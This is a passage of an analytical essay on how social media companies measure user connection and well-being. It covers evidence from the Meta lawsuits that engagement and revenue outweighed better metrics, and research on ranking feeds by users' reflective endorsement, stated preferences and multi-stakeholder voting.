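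Even a delay helps users, however. If a proxy works for a year and the company then needs three months to replace it, users have a decent feed most of the time. Some proxies are also harder to fake than others. Anyone can type five words in a few seconds, but to get high ratings from a random sample of viewers, a publisher has to make something that appeals to them. It might still do so by flattering or misleading them.

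The predictions are easier to fool than the viewers, as the bait example showed, so Stray and colleagues say that companies must keep comparing predictions with fresh survey answers. The viewer who gets 30 pieces of bait will keep rating them at 35. The next round of surveys will therefore show the gap between predicted and actual ratings, and the company can retrain its model.

This safeguard fails if people like each post but the feed as a whole does them no good. A man might sincerely rate every video highly during a year when he sees less and less of his friends. Only a broader measure, such as a loneliness questionnaire, could reveal this, but ranking changes hardly affect such measures. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce the number of teenagers who get unwanted messages from strangers, but raising general well-being is very hard.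 A company that took this advice might ask people to name their closest friends, as Facebook began doing in 2019, and then measure how often they miss those friends' news. The company could test that measure properly, but it would cover only a small part of connection.

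## The case that revenue overrode the metrics

Some critics think platforms had adequate measures of connection, or could have had them, and passed them over because advertisers pay for attention. A company that can measure how often people miss their closest friends' news, for example, still has to decide whether to act on the measure when doing so would cost it money.

Revenue can override a metric in three ways. A company may choose a worse proxy, such as the number of comments, because it also increases use of the app by bringing people back. It may have a good metric but reject a change that raises the score because the change makes people scroll less. Or it may give a good metric so little weight in its ranking formula that the feed hardly changes. Better measurement would not prevent the last two, because the company already has a good metric.

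Much of the newer evidence comes from lawsuits. *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that thousands of American families, school districts and public bodies accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube of designing their apps to be addictive for children, which the companies deny. The cases concern compulsive use by teenagers, not connection, but they have made public many internal documents about the companies' goals. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which lines to quote, and often left out the surrounding discussion.

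The courts have decided less than the headlines suggest. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* explains that the plaintiff had to prove only that social media was a "substantial factor" in harming her. YouTube argued that it resembles television and that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. In a separate federal case brought by state attorneys general, Meta settled in August before the judge ruled on liability.

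### Choosing a measure because it raises use

Facebook had a public motive for its 2018 metric, well-being, and a less public one, the fall in commenting. Hagey and Horwitz describe a training video in which an employee said that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would "probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The employee saw no conflict between these reasons, but the fear of losing users gave Facebook an incentive to prefer signs of friendship that also kept people active, such as a comment on a sister's photo, over those that didn't add to its activity figures, such as an ordinary phone call to her.

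This mixed motive doesn't prove that Facebook rejected a better measure. Staff had just over a month to set the weights, and they may have used comments mainly because they already had the counts.

The evidence about time spent is more direct. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email, now a court exhibit, that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement. School districts' lawyers quote him in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

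Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026 that Meta once had goals for the time people spent on its platforms but deliberately moved away from them to focus on usefulness (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*). Most of the documents about time dated from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors later "milestones", in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Zuckerberg denied these showed an effort to maximise scrolling and called time a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. A milestone can be a forecast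 or a target, so the figures alone don't show who was right.

Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" was that people use something more if it is valuable to them. Even if he is right, use is a good proxy for value only if more use also indicates more value. Diners linger in a restaurant when the food is good, but they also stay long when the kitchen is slow, so an owner who gives bonuses to the branches where people sit longest may be rewarding slow cooks.

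Meta's own researchers found that the time people spent on Instagram did not always reflect how much they valued it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites an internal presentation in which teenagers called the amount of time they spent on Instagram one of the "worst" things about it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also wrote in the order that Meta must maintain or increase its users and their engagement to keep its revenue up. She was deciding whether the states had enough evidence for a trial, and found that the two sides still disagreed about important facts.

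An Instagram slide lists clicks, likes, private shares and comments as examples of "Meaningful Interactions", and links them to sexually suggestive posts and hate speech. Clicks rise whenever people use the app more, whether or not they are having the conversations with friends that Zuckerberg promised in 2018. The school districts' lawyers quote the slide without its methods, so the strength of the link is unclear.

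### Rejecting a fix because it lowers use

The best-known refusal followed an April 2020 proposal by Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on false and divisive posts. She wanted the company to remove the part of its 2018 formula that boosted posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. After briefing Zuckerberg, she told colleagues in a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz that he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

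This is good evidence that Zuckerberg put the metric ahead of the fix, though it comes from Stepanov's account of the meeting. It is weaker evidence that he was thinking of revenue, since anyone who believed that MSI, the 2018 metric, measured connection would have been reluctant to lower it. But by 2020 Facebook's data scientists had been warning for more than a year that parts of the metric rewarded anger, so Zuckerberg had reason to doubt that it measured connection.

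Facebook also asked users to rate whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. In an internal analysis from 2020 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the posts that reached the most people, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, drew more "bad" ratings and fewer "good" ones than average. In November 2020, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times (*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*) that staff had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. Facebook then approved a weaker version, which left more of the posts in people's feeds and didn't reduce visits.

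This evidence supports the revenue view better than the Stepanov memo does, because the measure came from users' own judgments and the fix worked. But it doesn't explain why people visited less. Some may have missed posts they enjoyed, while others may have stopped checking an argument that had been upsetting them. Facebook would have had to ask those people to find out whether the fix had left them worse off.

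Simons described a case that involved revenue directly. He said Facebook's advertising system could detect that a woman had just had a baby, and showed new mothers advertisements for body creams and cosmetic surgery that might make them feel bad about their bodies. According to Simons, a colleague had worked on ways to change this but couldn't get them released because people would click on fewer advertisements. Simons was under oath, but he was recalling someone else's project, and the lawyers give no test results.

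Competition can make a company reject a fix that its executives would like to adopt. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that under the August settlement, teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits and warned that teenagers might move to another app. Meta would gain if its rivals had to follow the same rules, so its prediction isn't neutral. But if it is correct, replacing the executives with people who cared less about money would not solve the problem.

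The limit should also change what Meta gains from a more absorbing feed. A feed that could hold a teenager for four hours a day instead of three will earn Meta nothing extra if she has to stop at two. But Meta will still earn more if someone who used to spend half an hour a day spends an hour.

### Keeping a good measure with little weight

A company can truthfully say it offers a fix, yet change little, by putting it in a settings menu where almost nobody will use it. Instagram's like counts are an example. In an internal study, hiding the counts made people 2 per cent less likely to report comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Only 0.72 per cent of users hid the counts when they had to opt in, whereas 35 per cent left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default.

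However, Instagram may have left the choice to users for reasons other than revenue. The benefit of hiding like counts was small, the study found no change in general well-being, and 65 per cent of people didn't leave the counts hidden. The settlement now requires Meta to hide teenagers' like counts by default, under an order the judge signed on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

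Meta also tracked how product changes affected harmful content and other "integrity" problems. In the first half of 2021 it released more than 100 changes, 17 of which made such problems worse, according to an internal slide. If staff knew this before release, they gave the measure too little weight; otherwise, the failure was poor testing. A former employee testified that Meta did not check how the changes would interact and later discovered that their combined effect was harmful.

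Arturo Béjar, who worked on well-being at Instagram, thinks the company could have done far more with the measures it had. "This is a company that is incredible at taking a metric and reducing it," he told the federal court in August, The Next Web reports. In a 2021 internal survey, 27 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had witnessed bullying on the platform in a single week, and 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances. If Béjar is right, such numbers stayed high because the company didn't make lowering them a main goal.

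His argument works best for specific harms, which engineers have reduced when they tried, and is harder to apply to connection. Facebook's 2018 change barely changed answers to the survey question about whether people saw posts from those important to them, so executives had no obvious improvement to discard. None of these documents describes a well-tested measure of closeness that a company could have raised and chose not to.

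### Whether quality pays in the end

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles jury that it is "not good for the company, over the long run" to make profitable decisions that are poor for people's well-being. If he is right, even a company that cared only about money would protect its users, as long as it planned for the long run. Two long experiments give this some support.

Facebook removed some of the quality filters from the ranking of a randomly chosen group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active than people who had kept the filters. The filters against clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to carry advertisements) made the most difference. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also looked much better after three months than after three weeks.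 People seem to click on junk at first and then get tired of a site that keeps offering it.

A fix that pays in the long run can still lose inside the company. Suppose a new filter lowers use by 0.4 per cent in its first month, and the effect improves by 0.05 percentage points every month after that. These are invented figures, and the last column is in per cent of one month's normal use:

| Months since launch | Effect on use that month | Total gain or loss so far |
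|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40% | −0.40 |
| 6 | −0.15% | −1.65 |
| 12 | +0.15% | −1.50 |
| 17 | +0.40% | 0 |
| 24 | +0.75% | +4.20 |

This filter would fail a two-week launch test, and a team with a six-month goal would reject it too. After a year, it would be raising use but would still have lost money overall. The company profits only if someone is willing to wait almost a year and a half. Much of the apparent conflict between users and income could therefore be a conflict with short-term income only.

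The two experiments measured activity, not income, and the filters removed junk from the feed, which is very different from bringing friends closer. The experiments may also understate the benefit of good filters, because publishers would probably have produced more clickbait if Facebook had removed its filters for everyone.

Newer evidence is scarce. In a 2022 post, *Notifications: why less is more*, Meta's analytics team described a similar pattern when it sent Facebook users only a few notifications. Use fell at first but later rose, and users were more satisfied. Companies are more likely to publish a result like this than a test in which treating users more considerately lost them money. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual posts correlated with whether users stayed long term.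 Other survey questions didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence either way.

The District Court's order also cites a 2023 Instagram presentation, which called problematic use "a driver of churn", meaning that it makes people leave. Teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This gives Meta a financial reason to help them, but perhaps not a strong enough one. In a hypothetical case, an ordinary user spends an hour a day on the app and has a 2 per cent chance of leaving each month, so she stays for 50 months on average. A compulsive user who spends three hours a day and has a 4.2 per cent chance of leaving each month stays for about 24 months. If advertisements appear at the same rate for both, the compulsive user still sees over 40 per cent more of them in total. On these figures, Meta would lose money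 by helping her become an ordinary user, even in the long run.

### Broadcasters, non-profits and schools

If revenue is the main problem, organisations that don't sell attention should do better. Some public-service broadcasters give professional judgment a large role in their recommenders. Editors at Swedish Radio rate news clips for importance and qualities such as original reporting, and an algorithm uses the ratings to order the clips. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Inform, educate, entertain… and recommend?* (2022) that public broadcasters often judged their recommenders by engagement, as commercial firms do, because they struggled to turn values such as diversity into numbers.

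This could mean that measuring values is difficult even without a profit motive, though public broadcasters also face financial pressure. The BBC depends on a licence fee that politicians set, and has to show that enough people use its services to justify it. Its programmes also differ from posts by friends, so a good recommender for documentaries would provide little evidence about connection.

Non-profit social networks are closer to Facebook in what they offer. Mastodon is free software for running social networks, and volunteers and members' co-operatives run many of its servers. It shows posts from the people a user follows in chronological order and carries no advertising. If a survey found that Mastodon's users felt closer to one another than Facebook's, the profit motive would be only one possible reason. People who seek out a small network may be more sociable or share more interests.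 The survey also couldn't separate the effect of having no advertisers from the effect of not ranking posts for engagement.

A comparison of commercial services suggests that the way they earn money affects how well they support connection. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, did much better than X and YouTube in the Neely Center's survey on connection, so a profit-seeking owner doesn't rule out connection. When Meta announced advertisements for WhatsApp in 2025, it put them in a separate tab, away from personal chats, so it has less reason to interfere with conversations than to fill a feed. But WhatsApp, like texting, may score well mainly because people use it with those they already know.

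Schools offer a clearer example of a measure that became less accurate with no advertisers involved. Kentucky introduced a new state exam in 1992 and used the results to reward or sanction schools. A 1998 RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that fourth-grade reading scores on the exam rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, which is a very large gain. Over the same period, Kentucky fourth-graders' reading scores did not improve on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils with no rewards attached.

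The federal test served as a held-out measure because nobody was rewarded for raising scores on it. The two tests' somewhat different content is unlikely to explain such a large gap, though pupils could have improved at things that only the state exam covered. Schools had apparently learnt to prepare pupils for the state exam without making them much better readers in general.

Kentucky shows that pressure on a measure can spoil it even when nobody is selling attention, which counts against the view that revenue explains everything. But Kentucky's teachers still had strong incentives, including cash rewards for successful schools. The state was also judging the people who prepared the pupils, while Facebook judged posts by their audience's reactions. The Kentucky case therefore doesn't show how much of the trouble at Facebook came from pressure on the measure and how much came from executives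 who refused to accept lower usage.

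## Ranking by what users endorse on reflection

Even a company with no interest in advertising could build a feed that people regret if it assumed that they want whatever they watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would move the bowl out of reach. One remedy is to rank by endorsement, which is a user's judgment on reflection that what they saw or did was worth it.

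### Impulsive and reflective preferences

In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues propose, the platform wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side still wants another with probability q. The impulsive side reaches for the next item with probability p, even if the reflective side has had enough. An item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and W is what she would have gained by spending the time elsewhere. This gives two formulas:

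average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she is glad to watch and the second covers the ones she watches after she has had enough. She gets nothing from those extra items and loses W on each.

Suppose a woman watches short videos worth 1.5 each, and her time is otherwise worth 1. With q at 0.9, she is glad to watch ten of them on average. Here is what happens if the company changes the videos:

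| Feed | p | Videos she is glad to watch | Extra videos | Session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 × 0.5 = 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19, if she came | 5 − 9 = −4 |

Session length can't show whether the user is better off, because sessions grow from 10 videos to 14 whether the company makes the videos more interesting or harder to stop watching. With p at 0.9, visiting at all would leave her worse off, and in the model she foresees this and gives up the app. The company would see session length rise steadily and then drop to zero.

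Videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If each rise of 0.1 in p adds 0.04 to the value of every video, the woman does best when p is 0.5, where she watches 11 videos and gains 6. A company that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches nearly 19 videos and gains nothing.

This model leaves out revenue, so it supports the view that metrics fail because the proxies are poor. But it can't show how far impulsive and reflective preferences diverge on real platforms, and its assumption that the reflective preferences are the real ones is debatable. A man may later decide that he should have watched documentaries, even though the silly videos he swapped with his brother did him more good.

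### From fixing problems to asking for judgments

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at how companies had already changed large recommenders to serve values such as accuracy and well-being. They found that designers commonly notice a problem, define it, train a model to recognise it from examples that people have labelled, and then adjust the ranking.

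In one of their cases, ranking by clicks rewarded teasing headlines, so some companies began to measure how long people stayed on a page. Later, most large systems used models trained on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait. These models worked better than any measure designed by hand.

Stray and colleagues object that this approach is always late, because each problem takes months or years to fix. Designers address the problems that they and their friends notice, and judge them by their own moral views. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For instance, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

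They proposed four directions for work. Companies could borrow established measures of well-being and agree on standard tests for each kind of recommender. Users and other affected people could help design and run the system, as donors, drivers and recipients had done for a food-delivery charity. Recommenders could learn a person's values through continuing interaction, using their assigned metrics as evidence of what somebody intended and repeatedly checking their estimates. And companies could design around informed, deliberative judgments, which people make when they have the facts and time to think.

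The last proposal relies on endorsement, on the premise that people judge better afterwards than in the moment. Surveys give this premise some support, since many people say they watch more television than they endorse in retrospect.

### Reviewing a month's use

The paper gives an example of how a company could collect such judgments. The company would show a user a summary of her recommendations and use over the past month, ask her to spend some time thinking about it, and then ask how happy she is with it or how well it matches her goals. The proposal covers only collecting these ratings, and to rank by them, a company would also have to train a model to predict them.

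Suppose Marta opens her review on 1 April. It shows that she spent 22 hours in the app, 15 of them on short videos by strangers, and exchanged messages with nine friends. She finds the conversation where she and a cousin planned their grandmother's eightieth birthday, and forty videos about kitchen renovation from a week when she couldn't sleep. She thinks it over until the next day and gives the month 6 out of 10.

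That one rating covers perhaps 3,000 posts, and the company can't tell which of them helped, so it has to pool many people's answers. If people who talk to relatives more give higher ratings, that may just be because they have closer families. A better method is to show more posts from relatives to a random half of the users and compare the two groups' average ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the company needs about 700 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.0 to 6.3. It can then train a model on many such comparisons and favour the mix of posts that the model predicts people will rate highly.

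This method partly answers the by-product argument. Marta and her cousin were thinking about trains and cake, not about being close, and the review recorded the value of their conversation weeks later. So people can endorse a state that nobody was aiming for, and a company can collect that endorsement without disturbing it.

But once the company trains a system on the ratings, they become a target for the company. They need not become a target for Marta, as the dinner host example showed. They might if she expects a review every month and messages an old friend on the 30th because she has little to report. The company can mostly avoid this by asking rarely. If it asks one user in 500 each month, the average user is asked about once in 42 years.

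It would be harder to stop publishers from gaming the ranking. They would try to learn what makes people look back on a month with approval, and might produce posts that mainly look good in a summary. For example, a user may scroll past a meditation video in four seconds and still be pleased to see it on her list.

Another weakness is that users rate their experiences from memory. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993) had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained more pain. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended. A user might likewise rate a dull month highly because its last weekend was good.

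A written summary should help with this, but the company writes it. "You watched 1,900 videos by people you don't know" and "You kept up with nine friends" could both be true of Marta's March, but they would probably lead to different ratings. A company could raise the ratings by changing the summary instead of the feed, so somebody outside the company might have to set the wording.

People also adjust what they want to what they can get. Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes*, which he named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Marta's feed has shown her nothing from her old schoolfriends for three years. She has stopped thinking about them, so she doesn't miss them when she reads her review, and the company takes her high rating as a reason to carry on. She could judge better if she spent a month with a different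 feed and then compared the two, though she might get used to the new feed as well.

### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Nobody seems to have published a test of ranking a feed by monthly reviews. The closest large study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), asked people about single tweets. Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

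Compared with chronological order, the engagement ranking picked tweets whose authors were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). People liked its choices only slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So the ranking held people's attention even though it was barely better than chronological order at finding tweets they said they wanted.

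The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked by stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranking, and they made readers happier.

It had a political drawback, though. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. A left-wing reader would have seen fewer tweets from conservatives and fewer insults to the left, but about as many insults to conservatives as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. That rule came from the researchers' view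 of what is good for a society, so the improved feed was no longer based on users' wishes alone.

The simulation may exaggerate the downside. It had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and the pool may have contained few courteous tweets from the other side. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been glad of it after a month. A quick answer about a tweet also involves less reflection than Marta's review.

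Adaptation affects this study too. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so Twitter's earlier ranking had partly shaped the chronological feed that the researchers used for comparison.

The by-product argument doesn't count against this kind of ranking, because nobody has to try to feel anything. But the method doesn't refute the argument either, because a person can want more tweets about gardening without the tweets bringing her closer to anyone.

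### Designing a feed in advance

Another approach is to ask people to describe or build a good feed before they use it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 through surveys and one-hour interviews in late 2024. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Then they divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave far more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had not engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling.

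One participant once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts. The researchers left out four people who showed no such gap, so we can't tell from the study how common the gap is.

In the interviews, participants built a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. They put trustworthy sources near the top and were more satisfied with their feeds than with one that ranked the same posts by engagement. Their feeds also included about as many opposing views as the engagement feed. This seems to conflict with the Twitter study, but the researchers had chosen posts from both sides, and participants were choosing for somebody else while an interviewer watched. People may choose more high-minded reading for a stranger than for themselves.

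Choosing for somebody else has an advantage if the aim is to produce a by-product, as it did for the dinner host. However, the participants arranged news for an imaginary person and never learnt how well their choices worked for anyone.

Another problem is that people who design their own feeds leave things out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they would like. A chatbot then asked half of them questions, first about what the feed was for, then about which topics belonged in it, and then about qualities such as tone. Someone who had asked for sports news might realize from the questions that he wanted American football and no soccer. The other half revised their descriptions alone, with written advice on what to consider. Software used each participant's old and new descriptions to build two feeds from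 up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky, and the participant compared them. The session took about 40 minutes.

| Second description came from | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview also raised the share of posts that people liked from 50 to 56 per cent and cut the share they disliked from 28 to 22 per cent. Yet participants who had done the interview rated the posts in both of their feeds lower than the other participants did. Perhaps thinking about what they wanted had made them harder to please. If so, a company that interviewed its users might improve their feeds and still find the users less satisfied. Some people preferred their original feed because the new one was repetitive.

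These results suggest that interviews are a promising way to find out what people want to read. They don't show that people would choose an interview-based feed over a large platform's feed, because both feeds tested came from participants' own descriptions. They also don't apply to friendship, because the instructions told participants that the system couldn't provide posts from anyone they knew.

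This kind of interview can also record only what a person can foresee. Nobody would have told the chatbot in February that she wanted to plan a birthday with her cousin. If people tend to grow close while they are busy with something else, asking them afterwards is more likely to reveal it than asking them in advance. Stating the aim once needn't do harm, though, since a user can ask for more family news and then forget that she asked.

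A simpler method is to let people set weights on general values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used software to judge how strongly posts expressed 19 values, such as caring and achievement, and reordered people's own Twitter feeds to match their weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the new feed from their usual one without labels, but less reliably when they had combined several values. This doesn't show that the new feed was better for them. A post that expresses caring, such as a stranger's tribute to nurses, doesn't give the reader the care of a friend.

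### Interviews about sources of meaning

Joe Edelman, who developed Couchsurfing's metrics, later co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation that interviews people about what he calls sources of meaning. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), which he wrote with Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe, describes a trial of this approach. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to difficult questions, such as a request for advice about an abortion. When people gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what lay behind it. It then wrote a short card for the underlying value, listing what someone who lives by it pays attention to, and the participant could correct the card.

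Suppose a man says he values being a good friend. The interviewer asks for an example, and he remembers an evening with a friend who had just lost his job. His card might list "what he isn't ready to talk about", "whether he wants advice or company" and "moments when a joke would help". These are what he paid attention to as the two became closer, not the feeling of closeness itself.

This method fits the by-product argument better than the others because the card records what the man cared about besides closeness. A platform guided by the card could show him a friend's news of being laid off, and he would respond to the friend without thinking about a metric.

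Nearly nine in ten participants said that the process represented them well. That is evidence of a good interview, but the researchers were trying to guide a chatbot's advice and didn't build a feed. Ranking posts would need another model to connect "whether he wants advice or company" to particular posts, and that model could be as crude as a count of comments. Nguyen's worry about lost context also applies, because a card that strangers can read and compare holds much less than the man's memory of the evening. If the platform kept showing him the card, he might start checking himself against it while his friend was talking.

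### Reflecting while scrolling

People's wishes change, and a feed that learns from clicks tends to drift back towards what they click on. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore built a browser extension that asks people for their opinions while they watch YouTube's short videos. It suggests preferences such as "more science facts" or "no video games", occasionally asks whether a video fits one of them, and sends YouTube artificial views and likes to steer its recommendations. It can also insert or remove videos.

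The researchers recruited 15 people for a ten-day trial, with up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or correct the feed. With Compass, 49 per cent of videos matched what people had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. Compass users also felt more in control. They rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

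The result for time well spent is hard to interpret because the groups were so small. By the standard calculation, a trial with seven or eight people in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations or more, which would be enormous for a change to a feed. So Compass may have improved how well people spent their time without the trial detecting it. The closer match to people's stated wishes is not very surprising, since the software chose and inserted videos to produce it. The trial shows that software can bring a feed closer to those wishes, but not whether people are better off as a result.

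The prompts did keep people reflecting. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the seven people in the other group made one refinement in total. One of the seven forgot the system existed. People mostly won't reflect on their feed if they have to go somewhere else to do it.

Constant reflection also takes effort. In *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), 15 Bluesky users built their own feeds over several weeks by describing them in ordinary language and choosing sources and priorities. They discovered new posts and avoided irrelevant ones, but this took more effort than they were used to, and some found it mentally tiring. Compass was easier, and its users rated it about as usable as the version without prompts.

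But the prompts in Compass asked about subjects, and people set preferences for things like the history of the Beatles and restaurants in New York. A viewer can say whether a video is about the Beatles and still enjoy it. A platform designed to promote connection might have to ask her, in the middle of a conversation, whether it was bringing her closer to her sister. Mill's warning about asking yourself whether you are happy applies to that question too. The by-product argument therefore favours asking rarely and after the conversation, even though frequent prompts keep a feed closer to what people say they want.

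Most people will never build their own feed. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users do so on platforms that allow it. A company could instead review a few thousand people's use in depth and set the default feed by their answers. The people who agreed to take part would then decide what counts as worthwhile for millions who didn't, and they may well have more free time or fewer friends than other users.

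## Letting several groups define the metric

A user can rate only her own side of a relationship. A man might give his feed top marks because it shows him everything his former girlfriend posts, while she would be horrified to learn how closely he follows her. Dan might feel very close to Erik, who finds Dan's daily messages a chore. Connection requires both people to feel close and cared for, so a company that wanted to measure it would have to ask both. It might then use the lower rating instead of the average, because a pair who rate their friendship 4 and 4 out of 7 have the same average as a pair who rate theirs 7 and 1, but only the first pair have much of a friendship.

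Feeds also affect people who never rate them. A father may be very pleased with an evening of videos, even though his daughter gave up trying to talk to him while he watched. A boy with no account may find that his mother has posted photos of him in the bath. Musicians and other creators depend on the ranking to find an audience. A working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that letting people adjust their own feeds does not solve the problems that divisive posts cause for a whole community, and could make them worse. Some researchers therefore want the affected groups to define the metric together.

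### Voting on who gets the bread

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to places such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes 100 or more in a day, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives, so volunteers and recipients might want different things. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 23 people, including staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations, who designed an algorithm for matching food to recipients.

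Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food, and software inferred how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules and then decided which version represented them better. Ten picked the model the software had learned from their choices. One man kept his own rule, although it predicted his choices less well (76 per cent against the model's 90), because he thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

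For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. Participants thought that some groups should count for more than others. On average they gave the staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Here is an invented vote on a carload of bread, in which everyone in a group agrees:

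| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | Club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Pantry | Club |

Pantry: 46 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 103

Club: 46 × 1 + 24 × 1 + 19 × 2 = 108

Shelter: 24 × 2 + 19 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 89

The after-school club gets the bread because hardly anyone ranked it last, although only the volunteers ranked it first. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win with 125 points to the club's 100. So who gets the bread can also depend on how many votes each group has.

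The researchers ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same amount and 100 if one gets everything. According to *WeBuildAI*, the index was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the dispatchers. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, and the median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These simulated results are good, but they can't show whether volunteers would have accepted those trips.

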